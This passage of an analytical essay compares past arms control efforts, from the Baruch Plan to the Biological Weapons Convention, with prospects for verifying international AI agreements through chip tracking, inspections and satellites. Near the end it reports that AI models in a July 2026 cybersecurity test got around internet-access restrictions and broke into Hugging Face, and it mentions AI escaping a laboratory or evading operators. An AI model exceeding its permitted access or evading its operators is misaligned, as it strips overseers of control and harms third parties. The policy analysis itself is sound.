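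American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest of the Baruch Plan, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe while the Soviet Union was not, and the officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December. The haggling continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, according to the 2026 forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

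The United States and the Soviet Union probably could never have agreed on the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up six days before the vote. An introduction to papers from his personal files, in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, concludes that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Keeping the veto wouldn't have made the plan acceptable to them, because the original plan also put foreigners in charge of Soviet mines. It would also have let the United States keep its bomb and its secrets for several years while the Soviet Union had neither.

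This is strong evidence for step 3, that rivals can't reach an agreement, when one of them already has the decisive weapon and the other is a few years behind.

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in April 1972. It bans developing, making and storing such weapons, all of which the Geneva Protocol had left legal.

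The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A few germs can grow into a large stock within days, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so Western governments doubted that inspections would work. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories and factories that the Soviet Union built up from 1973 and that employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The West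 learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989 and Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's most senior officials, defected in 1992.

Alibek and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites as part of an exchange and found that they had been abandoned for years. Visits like this in the 1970s might have removed one of the Soviet Union's reasons for cheating, though it may have had others.

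Governments spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. Its ambassador complained that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues report that the Americans also worried that inspections would expose their companies' commercial secrets.

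The Biological Weapons Convention is the fatalist's best evidence against the claim that agreements can be checked and kept. It is weaker evidence for step 4, that holding back alone only hands the lead to the rival. The United States held back for two decades while the Soviet Union raced, and came to no obvious harm, because a lead in germ weapons was not worth much against a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

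### Submarines and bombers

In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the people aboard were safe. But a submarine has no room for another ship's crew, and one hit from a deck gun can sink it while it waits on the surface. On the first day of Britain's war with Germany in 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule.

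Limits on bombing cities failed more gradually. Britain and Germany both promised restraint in September 1939. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but according to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he feared Britain would bomb German cities in return. German bombers hit central London by mistake one night in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was bombing London deliberately.

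Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked better than rules about how to use them. That seems unlikely. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921, and the other naval powers refused because submarines were useful to them.

### Why inspection frightens the country inspected

An arms race is expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this can't be the whole explanation, because a country can show that it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect its weapons sites. Inspectors also learn things that would help them in a war. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack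 it.

Their model has two countries, one that might secretly build a weapon and one that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival notices it with probability τ. Let *G* be how much more the cheat gets from success than from punishment. Let *S* be the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses once its rival finds out, either by noticing the attempt or by seeing the finished weapon. Leaving out a small discount for delay, honesty pays if

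[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.1. The rival must then notice at least a third of failed attempts. If the weapon is easier to build, so that λ is 0.2, the rival must notice at least seven-eighths of them. If the weapon is instead more powerful, so that *G* is 100 and λ is still 0.1, the rival must notice at least eight-ninths. So the weapons that most need limiting also need the closest watching.

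If spies and satellites can detect enough cheating, the countries can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, the country that might cheat has to let inspectors in. The more they see, the more tempted its rival will be to attack or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses they found. Suppose the rival would do so once inspectors could detect more than 60 per cent of failed attempts. In the first example, any detection rate between 33 and 60 per cent is acceptable to both countries. In the other two, inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe, so the countries can't make a deal.

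In theory, if inspectors could learn only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, even on a weapon that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A country that saw its rival start to cheat could start arming at once, and would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. But this assumes that it can respond as quickly as it could have without the deal, which it can't do if it has dismissed its engineers and closed its factories.

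### How well the theory fits

Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to revive them when sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors for years. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, who slept in palaces large enough to hide weapons. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

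Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its forces because it was weaker than it looked. The navy's minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain couldn't keep its promise to defend it. Battleships were easier to limit because a competent spy could count them from outside the shipyard.

Some of the best evidence is in the online appendix. The Soviet Union rejected inspections at home throughout the 1950s, calling them a cover for spying, but accepted them in Antarctica in 1959. So it had no objection to inspections where it had no military secrets. The appendix also reports that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and make the United States look more peaceful by comparison. The failure of such negotiations isn't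 good evidence that agreement was impossible, because one side wasn't trying to agree.

The theory also fits the Baruch Plan. Foreign surveyors would have searched for uranium across the Soviet Union, and they might also have found military targets at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits the naval holiday that Churchill offered Germany less well. Battleships were as easy to count in 1912 as in 1922, so according to the theory the two countries should have made a deal. Germany refused, mostly because Tirpitz, who ran its navy, wanted the ships. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics gets in the way mainly because each country's hawks demand inspections that the other country can't safely accept, but Tirpitz wasn't worried about cheating. Their model treats a government as a single actor that wants to save money, so it doesn't account for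 an official like him, whose career depended on naval spending.

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic political upheaval makes agreements more likely because it makes rivals less sure of each other. A government that is certain its enemy will cheat doesn't bother to negotiate. If the enemy gets a new leader, the government may decide a deal is worth the risk, as long as it comes with strict inspections. This helps explain why the two superpowers agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, with Gorbachev new in power and Reagan weakened by scandal. It is less helpful in explaining why, after Stalin died in 1953, they took ten years to sign the first treaty limiting their nuclear weapons.

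*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) is more pessimistic than any of these theories. Trachtenberg argues that the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset it, so no meaningful agreement between them is possible. But a government can want to overturn the international order and still not want to pay for a particular weapon. The Soviet Union was dissatisfied with the international order when it agreed to limit its missile defences in 1972.

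### What Scharre and Lamberth found in past cases

Scharre and Lamberth argue that most arms limits fail, and that success depends on whether governments want a limit and whether they could make one work. Governments weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it is, and usefulness normally matters more. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but countries have found it much easier to give up gas.

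States are more willing to give up a weapon if something less cruel does the same job. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently has held so far, and it still allows armies to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet in the First World War without a treaty, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners found with one.

Whether a limit can work depends first on how clear it is. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule about which ships a submarine may sink. Success also depends on whether armies can obey the rule in battle, how many countries have to join, and whether they can see each other's violations. Scharre and Lamberth find that it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. In wartime, fear that the enemy will retaliate in kind matters far more.

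Wasil and colleagues examined five arrangements for controlling dangerous technologies and found serious violations, or credible accusations of them, in all five, including the three that had inspectors. Inspectors may still have limited the damage. After an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002, international inspectors were able to visit them before Iran had a bomb. Nobody had a right to inspect Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, and it grew for nearly two decades.

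Punishing a violator is harder than catching one. International inspectors can report a violation to the Security Council, but they can't do much else. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria after Syria kept using chemical weapons, and Baruch had wanted to prevent this kind of veto. Strong countries can also wreck an agreement without cheating. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

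NIPP (2026), the think tank that expects China to cheat on any AI agreement, also argues that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. That complaint is reasonable in the case of the Siberian radar that broke the treaty on missile defences, since the Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation. But patience worked in that case, because the radar came down and the treaty lasted another thirteen years.

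### How often do rivals agree?

Histories of arms control mostly cover agreements that rivals signed. One such case is enough to show that rivals can agree, but these histories are a poor guide to how likely they are to agree next time. Because they mostly leave out the attempts that failed, they make agreement look more likely than it is.

Vaynman counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven a decade, so they are only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her total includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", and calculate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These figures can't be used as success rates because they don't count the occasions when rivals might have agreed.

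A fair count would start with rivalries instead of agreements. The *CBM Dataset Manual* does this for confidence-building measures, the steps rivals take to reassure each other. It lists 125 pairs of rivals since 1939 and follows each pair year by year, for a total of 5,959 rival-years. If these pairs had made 100 arms control agreements, that would be only one for every 60 rival-years, a figure a fatalist could quote. But if each agreement lasted 15 years and none overlapped, rivals would have had one in force a quarter of the time, which could support a more optimistic view.

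The count would also have to include failed offers, like Churchill's, and informal restraint, as with the bayonet. It should include weapons that rivals could have built but never did, which are the hardest cases to find because they leave little trace. For each agreement, researchers would have to estimate what the rivals would have done without it. They would also have to decide what counts as success before they looked at the results.

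Whether the biological weapons ban succeeded depends largely on how success is defined. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the most successful agreements, though with some violators. That makes sense if success means that most countries don't have germ weapons and armies rarely use them, but much less sense if it means that the two leading rivals both kept their word.

### Do the factors predict anything?

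One way to test Scharre and Lamberth's factors is to apply them to a success and a failure as if the outcomes were still unknown. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a good example of a success, and the biological weapons ban is a failure if judged by whether rivals kept it.

| | Washington Naval Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, which counts against it | Doubtful, which counts for it |
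| Horror | Ordinary, which counts against it | Extreme, which counts for it |
| Clarity of the line | Exact tonnages, which count for it | A complete ban, which counts for it, though research on defences is legal |
| Number of parties | Five, which counts for it | Many, but few had serious programmes |
| Ease of checking | Easy for the number of ships, which counts for it, though harder for their weight | Very hard, which counts against it |
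| What happened | The five mostly kept the battleship limits for nearly 15 years, but in 1934 Italy began two ships well over the maximum size | The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades |

If every factor has equal weight, the germ ban should have done at least as well as the naval treaty. The factors match what happened only if checking compliance outweighs military value and horror combined. Scharre and Lamberth don't assign weights, so a reader who already knows the outcomes can always choose ones that fit. This makes the factors less useful for predicting whether an agreement will hold than for describing past cases.

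Checking seems to be the most useful explanation, if it means that rivals can see a violation in time to respond, with or without inspectors. It helps explain why limits on battleships held better than the ban on biological weapons. It also fits the Second World War, when the main armies made poison gas, which they could do unnoticed, but didn't use it against each other, which would have been obvious. But Churchill's proposed naval holiday and the rules on submarines and bombing all failed, though they would have been as easy to check as the Washington treaty. Being able to see a violation doesn't help much if an admiral can block the deal, or if crews can't obey the rules without risking their own lives.

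## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

In most of the agreements that lasted, members could see a violation in time to respond. A fatalist can accept this and say it is bad news for AI agreements, because software is easy to hide. Beyond this difference, Ali Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is worse for coordination on most of them. All the ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and he calls the last one a conjecture.

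| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI | How solid the AI rating is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme | A judgement, which other experts dispute |
| Motives | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic | Fairly solid |
| Separating civilian from military use | Hard | Hard, but enrichment is partly visible | Impossible | True of most models, less so of weapons built around them |
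| Checking | Inspectors for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are visible | Hard for software, easier for large data centres | Partly measured |
| Cost to reputation | High | Mixed | Low | A judgement, and opinion could change |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partial | None | A judgement |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copies | Fairly solid |
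| Time available for a treaty | Decades | Decades | Possibly much less | A conjecture |

The table makes AI look worse than it should, because the first three rows mostly restate the same fact, that AI is useful for nearly everything. Adding up the rows also doesn't predict much. Biological weapons score well on value, reputation and substitutes, yet the Soviet Union secretly built them after promising not to. Considering the differences one at a time is more useful.

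### Civilian and military at once

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of five papers published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The editors report that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. The main argument for this comes from Tristan Volpe and Jane Vaynman, whose work with Andrew Coe explains why states fear inspectors. Volpe and Vaynman place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector can check a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's armed forces, but one who examined an AI model closely enough to tell what it was for might also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses.

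However, an agreement doesn't have to distinguish civilian AI from military AI. A limit on the computing power used to train a model could avoid the question, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's ban on national uranium mines did. Inspectors would need to know how large a training run was, but not whether the model would design drugs or missiles. Countries could still use the models they already had, but they would also have to give up the economic benefits of larger ones, which Dasdan considers the most important barrier.

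Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that inspectors may also be able to check more without seeing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one method. A device records all the data going into and out of a data centre and turns it into time-stamped codes. Altered data would produce different codes. The owner declares what the computers were doing. If inspectors later ask about a particular period, the owner must show that the declared work matches the codes. The method doesn't help with computers the owner never declared.

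An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that checking AI in data centres should be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It finds the prospects much worse for AI inside weapons. Dasdan reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and that by late 2025 some could chase a target without human help once they had locked on to it. New software can change what a drone does, and no army wants to show its enemy the code. So the "dead zone" describes AI weapons well, but not giant training runs.

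Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of a treaty. The leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but they later moved the missiles into silos and left the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. An AI cartel might make it easier to limit AI weapons, but it would do little about loss of control, because a superintelligence that escaped from a civilian laboratory would be just as dangerous as one that escaped from an army.

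### Counting chips instead of missiles

AI models can't be counted by satellite as missile silos can, and anyone who has a model can copy it. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. An agency could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production. China's long struggle to get enough chips suggests that AI does have choke points, although Vaynman and Volpe say it lacks them.

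Governments could combine this with three other kinds of check:

- **Reporting.** Developers would have to declare large training runs. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* notes that the European Union already makes companies notify it of models above a threshold of about 10²⁵ calculations.
- **Inspection.** Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch registered data centres, and inspectors would rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched.
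- **National intelligence.** Each government would look for secret sites with satellites and spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests following the money and keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts a secret project would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds interviews with people such as cooling technicians and hardware suppliers.

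Satellite images can already expose false statements about data centers. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements didn't match what was happening there.

### What the checks would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper has the newest estimates of how small a data centre must be to escape outsiders' notice. The table adds the time each size of site would need to do 10²⁵ calculations with its chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed. It measures sites in H100s, common Nvidia chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

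| Size in H100s | Power | What it looks like from above | Would a satellite find it? | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Yes, unless someone hides it well | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Usually, unless someone hides it | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hospital's | Probably not | 10 months |
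| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container | No | 8 years |

The 10-megawatt detection threshold comes from a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer. His software found every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, or they may do worse because none of the sites in the sample were being deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Even Horinger, a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia, falls within that range.

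Ownership records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 each. Ownership records also don't establish where the chips are, and Epoch has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it.

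Whether these gaps matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed size, from 10²⁴ calculations in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁷. A site with 1,000 would reach 10²⁴ in about a month, and satellites would probably never detect it. So satellites could help enforce a limit on the largest runs, but enforcing a limit as low as 10²⁴ would depend on tracking the chips.

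Other places to hide computers may turn up. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them on the seabed, though it isn't clear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough to train a leading model.

### Spreading the work over many small sites

A cheat could also use distributed training to avoid building a large site. Many small groups of computers each process part of the data, work out how the model should change, and send the changes to each other over the internet. This is less efficient than training in one place, but no single site looks suspicious.

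The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, found a gap in its own draft treaty. The draft made countries register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Someone could have collected thousands of chips in groups just below the limit and, if inspectors found one group, denied that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting the memory in each unregistered group as well as its speed. In MIRI's simulations, this nearly doubled the cost of cheating and meant a cheater needed five times as many sites. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried.

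MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. If 1,000 people knew about it and each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, the chance that nobody would expose it in a year is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But this assumes that people decide independently, and a police state can frighten all of them at once. The Soviet Union hid the size of Biopreparat for 16 years, even though far more than 1,000 people worked for it.

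Chips are easier to control than germs in one important way, because nobody can grow a million of them from a hidden sample. If an agency tracks every new chip, a cheater has to rely on old ones, which wear out and become outdated. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chip tracking and whistleblowers should remain useful against distributed training, which makes inspections less effective.

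No combination of checks will make cheating impossible, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. War on the Rocks makes this point about the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, in which the numbers of inspections each side proposed were political judgements rather than seismologists' calculations. A government that thinks it could survive coming second needs less assurance than one that doesn't, so checks that satisfy one could easily fail to satisfy the other.

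### Better algorithms need fewer chips

Limits on hardware weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Those 1,000 chips would fit in a building that analysts couldn't distinguish from a hospital in satellite images.

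Tracking chips and inspecting registered sites would remain more effective than satellites, since both work chip by chip. Governments could also lower the limit every year, although they would then have to watch many more people. Or they could restrict research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks. Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so I expect restrictions on research to be the weakest part of any agreement.

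The best precedent for AI may change over time. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study by Vermeer (2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls worked as well as they did because inspectors could track physical things such as uranium. The American government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it failed because encryption is mostly software and knowledge. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls could suit AI that is dangerous and needs a lot of specialised hardware. If ordinary computers become sufficient, he warns, controls might fail as they did for encryption, and governments would have to rely more on norms among researchers. An agreement on chips could therefore delay dangerous AI for some years, but probably could not sustain a permanent ban.

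### Slow diplomats and private companies

In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Eoin McNamara (2024) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would also be hard to keep up to date. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, points out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI changes every six to 24 months.

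Diplomacy is slow mainly when governments don't want a deal. Negotiators finished the Washington Naval Treaty in under three months and the text of the 1963 test ban in ten days. An agreement that slowed AI down would also give inspectors more time to keep up.

Recruiting AI inspectors is a more practical problem. According to AMC Insights, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could solve this by paying inspectors more. A thousand inspectors at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, very little compared with what the companies spend on data centres.

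Another difference is that private companies are developing AI, while governments built the atomic bomb themselves. Eoin McNamara worries that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than the scientists who advised on nuclear weapons were, and that the US government will hesitate to regulate companies it relies on to stay ahead. Still, chemical weapons inspectors routinely visit private factories, and the ozone treaty closed down a profitable business. Private development even makes verification easier in one way, because companies that need customers advertise what their models can do, which a secret government project wouldn't.

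Despite his doubts, McNamara suggests that one power could start with a small voluntary step and press the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is most likely to try, partly because it is behind and would benefit from a slower race. But Europe's position also makes the plan weaker, since the United States and China have little reason to slow down just because Europe does.

### Would a great power give up the decisive weapon?

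Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, make the strongest historical argument against a joint slowdown. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The superpowers could give up germ weapons because they had nuclear ones. They limited missile defences only while those defences didn't work well.

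The record isn't quite so bleak, since rivals have agreed to limit powerful weapons. Five countries limited their battleships in 1922, and the superpowers scrapped missiles after 1987. But those agreements covered weapons that countries already had, and did not stop anyone from inventing a new one. Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to be right about new weapons, though their rule rests on very few cases because few technologies in history have been as powerful as the atomic bomb.

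They think the best-fitting precedent is non-proliferation, in which a few leading powers keep a technology and stop it from spreading. The leaders like this arrangement because it protects their position. It also needs less intrusive checks, since tracking goods across borders is easier than seeing what a rival does at home. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. The excluded countries would need compensation, perhaps access to AI services without the underlying models.

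An arms-race fatalist would object that non-proliferation leaves the leaders racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it could be enough if the danger levels off, for example because researchers learn to build AI that reliably does what people intend, and there is little to gain from taking further risks. If each more powerful system is worth a new risk, limiting the number of developers will only delay the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider limits on development verified by inspections and a single international project, and conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three is most feasible.

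All this matters less if AI doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, because nobody could rehearse the attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a country could survive coming second, and an agreement would be less risky. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe AI can do. A government that expects to lose everything will be hard to reassure, even if its fear is mistaken.

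### No Hiroshima

Vermeer doubts that people will ever fear AI as they came to fear nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb tests and Chernobyl. He thought in 2024 that the scenarios for an AI catastrophe were too vague to get governments to cooperate, and noted that even many who signed a 2023 call for a pause ignored it.

Hiroshima alone didn't produce an agreement, though. The test ban came only after fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened people again. Restraint can also come before a disaster. In the 1970s, biologists worried that bacteria with altered DNA might spread cancer, and they agreed to stop certain experiments before anyone had been hurt. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the experiments.

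That pause was short and involved a small number of scientists with little money at stake. A closer parallel may be the ozone hole, a measurable warning that arrived before most of the harm. AI could produce a similar warning, such as a system that causes serious damage while evading its operators. Governments that wait for such a warning risk getting none until it is too late.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

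Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Fujimoto and Benz describe it, a state would be deterred from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. The idea avoids Hunter Ash's objection that nobody can retaliate against a finished superintelligence, because the rivals would act before it was finished.

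For the threat to work, the rivals have to notice the project in time and be able to stop it. Suppose winning is worth 20 to a country, continued restraint is worth 3, and having its project wrecked is worth −5. If the chance of successful sabotage is *x*, a bid for dominance is worth

20(1 − *x*) − 5*x* = 20 − 25*x*

The country will hold back only if its rival has more than a 68 per cent chance of stopping the project. A rival with an 80 per cent chance of noticing the project and an 80 per cent chance of then wrecking it would succeed only 64 per cent of the time, which isn't quite enough. So this kind of deterrence requires about the same ability to find hidden data centres as a treaty does, but without the help of inspectors.

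Data centres are vulnerable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March. But Iran was responding to a military operation, and striking sites in the United States or China would be far more dangerous. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that a cyberattack or discreet sabotage is easier to deny but may do too little damage. Crippling the whole American AI industry would take a large military attack, which could lead to nuclear war. A government might doubt that its rival would go that far, and so carry on.

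The threat could also be strong enough to provoke an attack. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. That belief could easily be wrong, as the Americans were about the missile gap. The officers who received the false missile warning of 1979 could check it against their radars, but a government that suspected a secret training run would have no test as quick or reliable.

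## What AI companies and governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, neither the leading AI companies nor the United States and China had agreed on how fast or how far to develop AI. But they had made many promises, and a few companies had begun to act on theirs. A promise counts against step 3, the claim that rivals can't reach, check and keep an agreement, only if it is specific enough to break, others could notice a breach, and a breach would have consequences for whoever committed it. Unlike the battleship limits of 1922, most promises about AI don't do well on all three conditions.

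### Safety policies with an exit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Zhipu of China, promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. But each company sets its own level, which would make it hard for a rival to show that a company had broken its promise.

Several companies' safety policies also let them do less if a competitor does less. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that adjusting wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend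 on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a danger threshold without proper ones, because it would be adding little to a risk that already existed. In the earlier game, this means assuming that *r*, the chance of disaster when both rivals race, is barely higher than *q*, the chance when only one does. The argument fails if two careless developers are twice as dangerous as one.

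These exits also make the whole set of promises fragile. Suppose five companies have them, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of dropping its safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the others are then free to follow.

A company may include an exit in good faith. If it would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure, it does better to make a conditional one openly. But lowering safeguards to match a reckless rival is a poor way to retaliate, because it mostly endangers people other than that rival. A soldier on the Western Front who fired back, by contrast, hurt the unit that had fired at him.

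In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy further. It had originally promised not to train more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards. TIME reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders thought that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies signed a joint statement about competitive pressure, asking the industry to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed about when a slowdown would be prudent and whether preparing for one made sense. People became more alarmed when they learned that, during a cybersecurity test that month, OpenAI's models had got around restrictions on their internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

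Companies temporarily adjusted their pace over the summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the adjustments were "a good first step", but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious use of the extra time. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter on pacing. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

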